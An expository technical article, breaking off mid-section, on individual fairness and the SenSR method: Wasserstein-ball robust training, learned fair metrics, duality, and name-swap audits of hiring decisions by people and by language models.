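# Worst-case training over Wasserstein balls for individual fairness, compared with adversarial training and fairness penalties

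## Individual fairness, transport distance and worst-case loss

Individual fairness requires a model to give similar outputs to people who are similar for the task at hand. For example, a résumé screener that invites an applicant to interview should still do so if only the name on the résumé changes. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) formalized the idea mathematically. Many researchers then dismissed it as impractical because few tasks have an accepted measure of how similar two people are.

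*Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) turned the definition into a training method called SenSR. The method searches for the small shift in the training data that most increases the model's error, using a measure of distance that counts changing a person's race or gender as almost no shift. It then trains the model to perform well even on the shifted data. SenSR draws on distributionally robust optimisation, the study of decisions that still work well when the assumed probabilities are partly wrong, and on adversarial training, which makes models more resistant to tampered inputs. An alternative approach keeps the ordinary training objective and adds a penalty for unequal outputs.

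### Résumés that differ only in a name

Economists have long looked for this kind of unfairness with correspondence studies, in which they send employers matched applications that differ in one signal of identity. In the best-known, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, usually two stronger and two weaker ones for each advertisement. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones.

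Of the 4,870 résumés, those with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. The names were assigned at random, so other differences between the applicants cannot explain the gap. As its authors note, the study measured callbacks rather than job offers, and some employers may not have inferred race from the names.

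The same design works more cleanly on a model, because a model can be given the same résumé twice. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Most of the later models also favoured women.

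Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a different result for gender. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés, and all five gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The two audits differed in both the outputs they measured and the details they changed. Keita and colleagues varied pronouns and descriptive wording as well as the name. For example, a man might be described as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic", and this wording accounted for part of the gap.

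Yurochkin and colleagues call two inputs comparable when they are close for the purposes of the task, even if they differ in a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. They describe a correspondence study as a search for comparable inputs on which a model performs badly. Before an audit can begin, someone has to decide which inputs are comparable, such as whether a "decisive" résumé is the same, for hiring purposes, as an "empathetic" one.

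### The definition

In the notation of Yurochkin and colleagues, a model h is individually fair if

d_y(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L · d_x(x, x′) for every pair of inputs x and x′.

Here x and x′ are the feature lists of two people, and h(x) and h(x′) are the model's outputs for them. The function d_y measures how far apart the outputs are. The fair metric, d_x, measures how far apart the two people are for the task, and it ignores or discounts differences in sensitive attributes. Experts can supply this metric, or researchers can learn it from data. The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast outputs may change as people become less alike.

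Suppose two applicants are 0.05 apart in the fair metric, and the model gives them interview chances of 80% and 70%. If d_y is the difference in probability, the outputs are 0.10 apart. The model violates the condition at L = 1 and meets it with equality at L = 2.

The original version by Dwork and colleagues has no L, which amounts to setting it to 1. Its outputs are probabilities over decisions, which can change gradually. Fixed yes-or-no answers are either identical or as different as they can be, so a classifier that gives two near neighbours different answers violates the condition.

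A model that gives everyone the same chance satisfies the condition but is useless, so Dwork and colleagues asked for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy it. They showed that solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, finds such a classifier when the set of people is finite and known. Machine learning models usually have to handle people outside that set, so the classifier must still be extended to them.

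Group fairness instead compares averages across groups. Its simplest form, statistical parity, requires that two groups receive each decision at the same rate. Dwork and colleagues gave examples of how a classifier can satisfy this requirement and still treat individuals unfairly. A firm could interview the right number of minority candidates but deliberately pick unqualified ones, then use their failure to justify not hiring from the group. An advertiser could show a product to equal shares of two groups but, in one group, choose only people who would never want it.

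The audit by Gao and colleagues shows that an average gap can understate how often a name changes a decision. Changing the name changed GPT-3.5-turbo's decision in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8% of them. The model favored the White-named candidate in 953 of those pairs and the Black-named candidate in 443. These partly cancel in the average, leaving a gap of 2.12 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 3.01 points, but the decision changed in 3,643 pairs, about 15%. Some of these changes may have little to do with race and instead reflect a quirk in how the model handles a particular name. They still violate individual fairness if the fair metric treats names as irrelevant.

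Individual fairness also does not guarantee parity. If the fair metric puts most members of one group far from most members of another, a model may treat the groups very differently and still meet the condition. Dwork and colleagues showed that, when d_y is the difference in probability, L = 1 and all distances are at most 1, the largest possible gap in decision rates equals the earth mover's distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance people must move through the metric to turn one population into the other. SenSR uses a closely related distance between datasets rather than groups.

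### Moving probability between points

Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data. The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) is a number that grows as the model's output for input x gets worse, judged against the correct answer, or label, y; θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. With n training examples, the problem is

min_θ (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i).

The n training examples also define a probability distribution, P_n, that puts weight 1/n on each example. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss under P_n. This objective does not depend on how the model treats people who are not in the data, and a small group in the data has little influence on it. In a two-group example by Yurochkin and colleagues, logistic regression learns a decision boundary that is tilted to suit the majority and does poorly on the under-represented minority.

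Assessing how a model would perform on somewhat different data requires a distance between distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, explain the usual choice with piles of sand. Each distribution is a pile, and moving a unit of sand from one place to another takes a known amount of effort. The distance between two piles is the least total effort needed to reshape one into the other.

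A plan for moving the sand is called a coupling. Formally it is a joint distribution Π over pairs of points (z, z′), where the first point on its own follows P and the second follows Q. Π(z, z′) is the amount of probability that travels from z to z′. If c(z, z′) is the transport cost per unit, the Wasserstein distance is

W(P, Q) = min_Π E_Π[c(z, z′)],

with the minimum taken over all couplings of P and Q. In SenSR a point z is an input together with its label, and the cost is the squared fair metric, d_x(x, x′)², when the labels agree. When they differ the cost is infinite, so probability can move between people but never from "invite" to "reject".

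In an invented example, three résumés are all labeled "invite". Emily's and Lakisha's are identical except for the name, and the fair metric puts them 0.1 apart. Greg's describes a quite different career and is at distance 1 from both. The transport cost per unit of probability is the squared distance, so it is 0.01 between Emily's and Lakisha's résumés and 1 between either of them and Greg's.

Suppose the training data put probability 0.7 on Emily's résumé, 0.3 on Greg's and none on Lakisha's, and a second population puts 0.4 on Emily's, 0.3 on Greg's and 0.3 on Lakisha's. One coupling moves 0.3 directly from Emily to Lakisha, for a total of 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. Another moves 0.3 from Emily to Greg and a different 0.3 from Greg to Lakisha, for a total of 0.6. The distance is the smaller total, 0.003. Moving 0.3 from Emily to Greg instead gives a distance of 0.3, so the population with different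 names is a hundred times closer to the data than the one with different careers.

### The worst distribution in a ball

A Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the data is the set of all distributions P with W(P, P_n) ≤ ε. Distributionally robust training chooses the model whose worst expected loss over that set is smallest:

min_θ max_{P : W(P, P_n) ≤ ε} E_P[ℓ(θ; z)].

The general form of the problem, which allows any set of distributions in place of the ball, is much older than machine-learning fairness. Kuhn and colleagues, who call this set an ambiguity set, trace the problem to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how many newspapers a vendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. When the set is a ball of radius zero, it contains only the distribution of the training data, and the problem reduces to ordinary training.

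The meaning of ε depends on how the Wasserstein distance is defined. The textbook p-Wasserstein distance uses the p-th power of a metric as its cost and takes the p-th root of the result. Yurochkin and colleagues omit the root, as do Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, so ε in SenSR limits the average squared distance.

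Two hypothetical models, with ε = 0.01, show what the change of objective does in the three-résumé example.

| | Loss on Emily | Loss on Lakisha | Loss on Greg | Average loss on the data | Worst average loss in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the name | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Model that ignores the name | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Ordinary training selects the model that uses the name because its average loss is lower, and Lakisha's résumé is not included in that average. Within the ball, moving all of Emily's 0.7 probability to Lakisha uses only 0.007 of the 0.01 transport budget. The remaining 0.003 moves a little of Greg's probability to Lakisha too, which raises the model's loss to 0.85. For the model that ignores the name, moving probability from Emily to Lakisha does not raise the loss. Only shifting probability to Greg does, and Greg's résumé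 is far enough from the others that the whole budget moves just 0.01. Robust training therefore selects the model that ignores the name, giving up some accuracy on the original data.

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can check them one by one; a dual form of the problem makes the search practical.

### Why reweighting the data is not enough

Many robust methods use a different kind of ball, in which distributions may differ from the data only in how much weight each example gets. They measure the change with an f-divergence (some authors write φ):

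D(P, P_n) = Σ_i q_i f(p_i / q_i),

where q_i is the weight of point i in the data, p_i is its new weight, and f is a convex function that equals zero at 1. Choosing f(s) = (s − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence; s log s − s + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With either choice, putting any weight on a point that had none makes the divergence infinite, so the ball never reaches beyond the people in the data.

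Lakisha's résumé has no weight in the example, and reweighting cannot give it any. At worst, a ball that only allows reweighting moves weight from Emily to Greg. However large the ball's radius, the model that uses the name never has a higher worst-case loss than the other model, because its loss on Greg is the same 0.5 and its loss on Emily is lower.

Kuhn and colleagues note, however, that some f-divergences, including total variation, stay finite when probability moves off the data, although most work adds a rule that forbids such moves. Without that rule, a total-variation ball can include distributions that give probability to Lakisha's résumé. But total variation ignores distance, so it treats a change of name the same as a change of career, and the fair metric has no effect on which distributions the ball includes.

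Reweighting can help with fairness. Yurochkin and colleagues cite 2018 work by Hashimoto and co-authors, which uses a χ² ball to stop the training algorithm from neglecting minority groups that suffer high losses. This helps people who are in the data but have little effect on the average. But a correspondence study compares an applicant with the same applicant under another name, who may not be in the data at all.

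The wider reach of the Wasserstein ball also has a statistical advantage. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) observe that if the true distribution is continuous, a Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite sample can never contain it, whereas a Wasserstein ball of suitable radius contains it with high probability.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) warns that Wasserstein sets can include many distributions that are inconsistent with the original data, and that guarding against these makes a model too cautious and worse on average. In a fairness application, for example, the ball may include a point halfway between two résumés in feature space, even if no one could write a résumé that matches it.

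### Adversarial training

Adversarial training grew out of a different problem. Image classifiers that perform very well on ordinary pictures can fail on copies altered so slightly that people cannot see the change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the remedy as a single formula:

min_θ E_{(x, y)} [ max_{δ ∈ S} ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ].

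For each example x with label y, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any change δ in the allowed set S can cause. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to make this loss small on average. Mądry and colleagues mostly let every pixel vary by up to a fixed amount. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried on handwritten digits, and 46% on a harder set of small colour photographs.

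## How the fair metric decides which shifts count

Mądry and colleagues gave every pixel the same fixed limit. SenSR uses the fair metric instead, so what counts as fair depends entirely on that metric. Suppose the distance between Emily's and Lakisha's résumés in the three-résumé example were 1 instead of 0.1, with the same data, loss and training method. The budget of 0.01 would then allow only 0.01 of probability to move to Lakisha. The worst average loss would be 0.298 for the model that uses the name and 0.431 for the model that ignores it, so robust training would select the model that uses the name.

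Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) recall in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* that Dwork and colleagues left the choice of metric to regulators or civil rights organisations. Mukherjee and colleagues set out to learn a metric from data instead.

### A distance with free directions

SenSR uses a Mahalanobis distance, in which a matrix Σ sets the price of movement in each direction:

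d_x(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀ Σ (x − x′).

With the identity matrix I as Σ, this is the ordinary squared straight-line distance. To make some directions free, Yurochkin and colleagues place them in the columns of a matrix A and set

Σ = I − P_A.

P_A is the projector onto the sensitive subspace, the set of all linear combinations of those columns. It keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and drops the rest. The matrix I − P_A does the reverse, so the metric counts only differences outside the sensitive subspace.

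Suppose a hiring dataset has three features: experience and time spent on career breaks, both in standard deviations, and gender, coded 0 or 1. The simplest choice is to assign zero distance only to changes along the gender direction, (0, 0, 1). The squared distance is then Δ₁² + Δ₂², where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences in experience and career breaks.

A model can still infer gender from the other two features if women in the data tend to have less experience and longer breaks. Suppose the direction that best separates women from men is w = (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Making w free as well gives

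Σ = [0.64, 0.48, 0; 0.48, 0.36, 0; 0, 0, 0],

with semicolons between the rows, and the squared distance becomes (0.8Δ₁ + 0.6Δ₂)².

| Difference between two applicants | Squared distance, gender free | Squared distance, gender and w free |
|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 0 | 0 |
| Gender, 0.6 less experience, 0.8 more career breaks | 1 | 0 |
| 1 more experience | 1 | 0.64 |

Under the second metric, the pair in the middle row are fully comparable, and a difference in experience alone counts for about a third less than under the first metric.

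Because the fair metric assigns zero distance to moves along the sensitive subspace, a Wasserstein ball of radius zero contains the training data and every other population that can be reached by moving people along that subspace.

The distance also depends on the units of each feature. Recording experience in months instead of years, with the same Σ, multiplies its contribution to the squared distance by 144. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, treats the choice of features as part of the fairness standard because the same matrix gives different distances in different coordinates.

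### Directions from a classifier

One way to find directions such as w is to train a simple model to predict the sensitive attribute. Yurochkin and colleagues fit a softmax regression, in which the probability that person x belongs to group l is proportional to exp(a_lᵀx + b_l). The coefficient vectors a_l give the directions that best distinguish the groups, and their span is the sensitive subspace. For an attribute measured on a scale, a different regression model can replace softmax regression.

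They used a version of this method on Adult, a census dataset. After cleaning, it covers 45,222 people, and the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. About 31% of the men do, and 11% of the women. The researchers first set the gender entry to zero for everyone, then fitted a logistic regression to predict gender g_i (0 or 1) from the remaining features:

w_g = argmin_w (1/m) Σ_i [log(1 + exp(wᵀx_i)) − g_i wᵀx_i] + γ‖w‖₂.

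Here Σ_i is a sum over the m people, and the last term, with γ = 0.1, keeps the coefficients small. They then added the vectors e_g, which is 1 in the gender entry and 0 elsewhere, and e_r, which is 1 in the race entry and 0 elsewhere. The sensitive subspace is the span of w_g, e_g and e_r.

This construction treats gender more thoroughly than race. It ignores differences along a direction based on features that help predict gender, but for race it ignores only differences in the race entry itself. Changes in features that correlate with race therefore still count fully toward the distance, except where they overlap with w_g.

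The method needs the sensitive attribute only to learn the metric, and only for a subset of people. Yurochkin and colleagues point out that the classifier can then be trained and used without the attribute, which helps where privacy rules restrict access to it. Their Adult experiment did not test classification without the attribute, since the classifier's inputs included gender and race.

### Directions from comparable examples

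For text, there may be no gender or race column to predict. Mukherjee and colleagues' FACE algorithm (Factor Analysis of Comparable Embeddings) instead starts from groups of examples that people agree should be treated alike. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words or sentences, and assumes that each embedding φ has three parts:

φ_i = A u_i + B v_i + noise.

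The vector u_i holds the sensitive attributes of example i, and v_i holds the attributes relevant to the task. Nobody observes either vector. But v_i is nearly constant within a group of comparable examples, so subtracting the group's average embedding from each member's embedding removes most of v_i's contribution and leaves mainly sensitive variation. FACE pools these differences from all the groups and applies a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much the differences vary along them. The top k directions form the sensitive subspace.

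*SENSEI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) used FACE for a classifier of toxic comments. Yurochkin and Sun made copies of comments such as "Some people are gay", replacing "gay" with other words from a list of 25 identity words, such as "straight" or "muslim". They embedded all the versions with BERT, a language model, and kept the top 25 of 768 directions. For a second task, predicting people's occupations from short biographies, they swapped male and female pronouns. Each group then contained only an original and its swapped version, so FACE reduced to a singular value decomposition of the differences between their embeddings.

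FACE does not need data on anyone's gender or race, but someone must know which words, such as names, signal them. Mukherjee and colleagues treated 1,200 popular New York baby names as a single comparable group and tested the resulting metric on known biases in word embeddings. One test measures how much more closely male names sit to career words, and female names to family words, than the reverse. The effect size was 1.69 with ordinary embeddings, 1.24 after freeing 3 directions and 0.53 after freeing 50. A harmless association, of flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, weakened only from 1.58 to 1.27. With 50 directions freed, five of the seven unwanted associations they tested were no longer statistically significant. The link between male terms and mathematics remained significant, perhaps because names alone do not capture everything about gender.

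FACE goes wrong when the members of a group also differ in relevant ways. Mukherjee and colleagues bound the error in Σ by a term that shrinks as the data grow, plus a bias

b = 1 / (s/r − 1),

where s is the smallest variance along any sensitive direction and r is the largest variance from everything else. If s is five times r, the bias is at most 0.25. If it is only twice r, the bound is 1, which is no help because two projectors never differ by more than 1 on this measure. More data of the same kind do not reduce b.

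Removing a subspace from embeddings is also a common debiasing method. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness in language processing, describes the usual method as finding a bias subspace by principal component analysis, usually with a single dimension, and subtracting each embedding's projection onto it. Compared with that single dimension, 25 or 50 directions is a lot.

Even a large linear subspace can miss some information about a sensitive attribute. *FairSplit* (2026) divides embeddings into a "fair" part and a "sensitive" part. For embeddings from the image-and-text model CLIP, a linear classifier recovered the sensitive attribute from the fair part with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) of 50–64%, where guessing gives 50%. A small neural network still recovered it in every setting. In a fair metric, such traces would leave some distance between people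 who differ only in a sensitive attribute, so moving between them would count against the ball's radius. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to remove such traces by learning a projection that makes the whole distribution of embeddings look the same for each group. The number of dimensions they keep controls how much information the projection removes.

### Asking people who is similar

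A metric can also come from direct judgements. Mukherjee and colleagues' second algorithm, EXPLORE, takes pairs of examples with a yes-or-no answer to whether they are comparable. It assumes that the probability of "yes" is

2 / (1 + exp(d²)),

where d² is the squared distance between the two. The probability is 1 at distance zero, about 0.54 at d² = 1 and under 0.04 at d² = 4. EXPLORE searches for the Σ that makes the observed answers most likely. The result can put many different prices on different directions, while a projector only makes them free or charges the full rate. EXPLORE also tolerates inconsistent answers better than FACE. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE where clean groups such as names exist, and EXPLORE where people disagree more.

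In their experiments, a rule labeled the pairs instead of human judges. On Adult, they called two people comparable if they were of opposite gender and in the same income bracket, and incomparable if their brackets differed. They also made the metric ignore differences along the direction that predicts gender. The pairing rule requires the gender and income of everyone in the pairs, even if the final classifier never sees gender. It also treats past income as the measure of who is alike, so a woman in a lower bracket than an equally qualified man because of discrimination would count as incomparable to him.

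Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, ask an easier question: is person i more similar to j or to k? Earlier work by Ilvento had combined such questions with a few numerical ones ("how far apart are these two?") and required the comparisons to be free of mistakes. Olson and colleagues use only the comparisons and allow errors. In their model, the probability that a judge picks k is

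1 / (1 + exp(d²(i, k) − d²(i, j))),

so mistakes are common when j and k are about equally far from i and rare when one is much closer. The algorithm first makes a rough estimate of all the pairwise distances, recovers a starting matrix from them, and then refines it by gradient descent. The researchers proved that the estimate approaches the true matrix as the number of people grows.

They then trained classifiers with the learned metric and measured how much the loss rose when an auditor moved people to comparable points. The results under the learned and the true metric differed by less than 1%. However, the answers were simulated from randomly chosen metrics, using the same error model that the algorithm assumes. The experiments also used half of all possible comparisons. For the synthetic datasets of 120 people, that is several hundred thousand answers, far more than a panel of experts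 could give.

### Learning the metric and the classifier together

All these methods fix the metric before training. Zhang, Luo and Huang, in *Unified Fairness from Data to Learning Algorithm*, argue that a metric chosen separately may suit the classifier poorly, so they train one neural network for both. The network maps each person to a point in a new space. At each training step, the algorithm picks two people with different labels and creates an altered copy of the first, within a fairness tolerance. The loss falls as the copy moves closer to the original and as the person with the other label moves farther away. To classify someone new, the method uses the five nearest training examples.

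As printed, the algorithm takes only features and class labels, so it needs no sensitive attribute but also has no information about which differences are sensitive. On Adult, gender helps to separate high earners from low earners, so a metric trained to separate them could easily learn to place men and women farther apart. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless report that predictions stayed the same for 99.5% of people when gender and race changed, compared with 98.4% for SenSR. The reason is unclear from the published description. It is also hard to judge how much accuracy the method loses, because the column that lists its accuracy as 80.4% includes figures for several rivals that Yurochkin and colleagues reported as balanced accuracy.

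### When a legitimate feature is projected out

In the hiring example, making w free protects women from a model that infers gender from career breaks, but it also restricts how the model can use experience. A linear score that doesn't change along w must be a multiple of 0.8 × experience + 0.6 × career breaks. If the model gives an applicant credit for experience, it must therefore give three-quarters as much credit for an equal amount of career break. An employer who needs experienced staff would object that the metric treats a real difference in qualifications as a difference in gender. If w isn't free, however, the model can mark women down for their breaks.

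Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, describe the same problem in CV screening. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so removing gender from the embedding of a CV can also remove information about the applicant's profession. Their method, SPLICE, looks for a projection P that satisfies two conditions:

P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y),

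where z is the sensitive attribute and y is the label. The first condition stops any linear classifier from predicting z, and the second preserves the linear relationship between the features and the label.

Holstege and colleagues also proved a limit on how much this helps. If a linear classifier is retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients), all projections that remove the same subspace lead to the same predictions. SPLICE can still help when the classifier is frozen or regularised. In a fair metric, switching to another projection that removes the same directions leaves the same pairs of people at distance zero and can only change the distances between other pairs.

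Removing a group's direction can hurt that group. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a 2026 survey, cites an experiment in which Parekh partly projected an accent subspace out of a speech recogniser. Both the recogniser's overall error rate and the gap between accents grew, which the survey attributes to accent being entangled with information needed for recognition. Parekh changed a frozen model rather than a metric, so a model trained with SenSR might adapt better, but it could not recover a distinction that the metric ignores.

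*Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) divides the feature space more finely, separating directions that predict only the label from those that predict both the label and the sensitive attribute. The first kind can safely stay, but someone still has to decide whether to keep the second. Metrics built from causal models are one attempt to make that decision, based on how the attribute influences each feature.

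### Can anyone agree on a metric?

The lack of an accepted metric is the oldest objection to individual fairness, and Mukherjee and colleagues call it the main barrier to wider use. They reply that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree. A metric can encode what people agree on, and training can then at least reduce the biases covered by that agreement. This argument is convincing for names, because hardly anyone thinks a name should affect a job application.

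It is less convincing for criminal justice. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 people pairs of real defendants with similar criminal histories, one rated low-risk and the other high-risk, and asked whether the different ratings were fair. When participants saw only the criminal histories, they were split on whether the pairs deserved the same rating, with 54% of the answers being "fair". When they also saw race, sex or age, the figures were 56%, 54% and 58% respectively, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

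Nguyen and colleagues concluded, largely from legal and policy arguments, that a similarity measure for such tools should account for age and sex but ignore race. Yet only 17.5% of their participants thought a risk model should use sex as an input, and 35.5% thought it should use age. Participants were much closer to a consensus on race, which 6% thought a model should use.

Another reply is to do without an explicit metric. Olson and colleagues point to two methods that do this. In one, by Gillen and co-authors, a judge identifies unfair decisions as the model makes them. The other, by Jung and co-authors, learns from judgements about whether one person should be treated better than another. The results still depend on who the judges are. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) notes that the people affected by a system often have ideas of fairness that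 differ from experts' usual practice, and that researchers have mostly asked them to choose among experts' measures.

Shah accepts that communities will disagree and calculates how much scores must change to satisfy more than one of them. Suppose five applicants have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. One standard requires the first and second applicants to be within 0.05 of each other, and the third and fourth as well. Another requires this of the second and third, and of the fourth and fifth. Either standard can be met without changing any score by more than 0.1, but meeting both requires every neighboring pair to be within 0.05, so some scores must change by 0.4. With n applicants, the largest change needed to meet every plausible standard at once can be up to n − 1 times the largest change needed to meet any one of them. If only one of the two standards applies, repeatedly asking a panel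 about one pair from each can identify it and reduce the necessary change to 0.1.

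## How the worst case is found and trained against

With a fair metric in place, SenSR has to find the distribution in the Wasserstein ball that gives the model its highest expected loss:

sup_{P : W(P, P_n) ≤ ε} E_P[ℓ(θ; z)].

The supremum (sup) is the maximum loss, or the value the loss approaches if it never reaches a maximum. The infimum (inf) is the equivalent for a minimum. A distribution can spread probability over any points in feature space, so a direct search for the worst case would have infinitely many unknowns. A result called strong duality replaces it with an ordinary search for each training example, plus a search for a single number, the multiplier λ. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) calls strong duality the main tool of distributionally robust optimisation.

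### From distributions to single examples

A distribution lies in the ball if some transport plan turns the training data into it at an average cost of at most ε. Finding the worst case therefore means choosing how to distribute each training example's probability of 1/n over one or more new inputs x′. The example's label stays the same, because changing it has infinite transport cost. The average squared distance moved over all the examples must not exceed ε, and this shared limit is the only constraint that links them.

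The dual problem drops the budget and charges a price λ for distance instead. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved that for a broad class of costs and losses the worst-case loss equals

inf_{λ ≥ 0} { λε + (1/n) Σ_i sup_{x′} [ℓ(θ; x′, y_i) − λ d_x(x_i, x′)²] }.

The easier half of the proof shows that, for any λ ≥ 0, the dual expression is at least as large as the average loss of every plan within the budget. Such a plan's average cost is at most ε, so adding λ(ε − average cost) to its average loss cannot lower it. The result is λε plus the average of "loss minus λ times squared distance". Replacing each example's destination with the best possible one cannot lower this average, and it gives the dual expression. The harder half shows that the dual expression at the best λ equals the worst-case average loss over plans within the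 budget.

*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves the duality by looking at how the worst-case loss changes with the radius ε. The worst-case loss never falls as ε grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. It is also concave, so equal increases in ε add less and less loss. This follows from mixing the worst-case transport plans for two radii, sending half of each example's probability according to each plan. The mixed plan has a transport cost of at most the average of the two radii and produces the average of the two losses, so the worst-case loss at the halfway radius is at least that high. A concave curve lies on or below all its tangent lines and touches one of them at each point. Each λ in the dual gives the line with slope λ, and the infimum is reached by the line that touches the curve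 at ε. The best λ is therefore the rate at which the worst-case loss would rise if the radius grew a little.

The three-résumé example from earlier, with probability 0.7 on Emily's résumé and 0.3 on Greg's, shows this in numbers. For the model that uses the name, and with the three résumés as the only possible destinations, the two searches compare the following values of loss minus λ times squared distance:

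| Starting résumé | Go to Emily's | Go to Lakisha's | Go to Greg's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily's | 0.2 | 1.0 − 0.01λ | 0.5 − λ |
| Greg's | 0.2 − λ | 1.0 − λ | 0.5 |

At λ = 0.5, Emily's best destination is Lakisha's résumé, with a value of 0.995, and Greg's best value is 0.5. The dual expression is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.995 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.8515, and every other λ gives a higher number. Moving the probability by hand gave the same worst-case loss, rounded to 0.85.

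The worst-case loss in the example is also concave in the radius. Up to a radius of 0.007, the budget is used to move Emily's probability to Lakisha's résumé, and the loss rises at a rate of 80 per unit of radius. Beyond that, only Greg's probability is left to move, and the rate drops to 0.5. At a radius of 0.307, all the probability is on Lakisha's résumé, so more budget changes nothing and λ is zero. Blanchet and Murthy showed that, in general, a worst-case plan uses the whole budget when the best λ is positive, and that when the best λ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the probability to wherever the loss is highest.

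Greg's search ends in a tie at λ = 0.5, since staying put and moving to Lakisha both give 0.5. The budget determines how much of his probability moves. After Emily's move, 0.003 of the budget is left, enough to move a hundredth of Greg's 0.3. A program that sends each example to a single destination can't split his probability this way. Blanchet and Murthy showed that the worst-case plan is unique when every example has a single best destination.

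Their theorem does not quite fit SenSR because it assumes finite costs that are zero only between identical points, while SenSR allows movement in some directions at zero cost and assigns an infinite cost to changing a label. The version by Zhang, Yang and Gao covers both. It allows any measurable loss and requires only a zero cost from each point to itself and a technical condition on measurability. It can fail at a radius of exactly zero. In their counterexample, all the data sit at the point 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The worst-case loss is 0 at radius zero but 1 at any positive radius, because moving the data slightly has a cost close to zero. A count of errors can jump in the same way at a decision boundary.

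### The unfair map

For a given λ, the inner search assigns each training example a destination:

T_λ(x_i, y_i) ∈ argmax_{x′} [ℓ(θ; x′, y_i) − λ d_x(x_i, x′)²].

Yurochkin and colleagues call T_λ the unfair map because it maps each person in the data to a comparable input on which the model performs badly. In the résumé example, it maps Emily to Lakisha. An auditor can read the map's output case by case, as an economist reads the results of a correspondence study, except that the search determines which details change.

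MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *SenSR* (2019), a summary by the researchers, illustrates the unfair map on their two-group example. For a classifier that favours the majority, the map moves members of the minority towards the majority group. Since it moves an example only when the loss rises by more than the penalty for the move, this shows that the classifier's answer gets worse when little but the group changes. A fair classifier for the same data treats the two groups identically, so moving an example from one group to the other does not raise the loss.

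### A definition of fairness based on loss

Yurochkin and colleagues use the worst-case loss to define distributionally robust fairness (DRF). A model is (ε, δ)-DRF if

sup_{P : W(P, P_n) ≤ ε} E_P[ℓ(θ; z)] ≤ δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the model that ignores the name satisfies the definition because its worst-case loss is 0.431, but the model that uses the name does not.

The definition by Dwork and colleagues compares the model's outputs with each other, while DRF uses the model's loss and so measures accuracy as well as fairness. A model that gives every applicant a 50% chance is perfectly fair to individuals, but its logarithmic loss is 0.69 on everyone, so it fails at δ = 0.5. A model with a loss of 0.1 on Emily's résumé and 0.4 on an otherwise identical one from Lakisha could pass. The rise from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss isolates unequal treatment better. In the résumé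 example, the rise is 0.56 for the model that uses the name and 0.001 for the one that ignores it. Yurochkin and colleagues prove results about both the worst-case loss and this rise on new data.

The definition also relies on the labels. If past recruiters invited Emily and rejected an equally good applicant called Lakisha, the search changes the name on each résumé but keeps the label, so training also pairs Lakisha's name with "invite" and Emily's with "reject". The model cannot fit both the original and the changed examples, and its worst-case loss is lowest when it gives the two résumés the same intermediate chance of an invitation. This removes the effect of the name, but the method cannot identify which of the recruiters' decisions was the mistake.

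### The training loop

SenSR minimises the dual expression over the weights θ as well as over λ. Each step of training has four parts:
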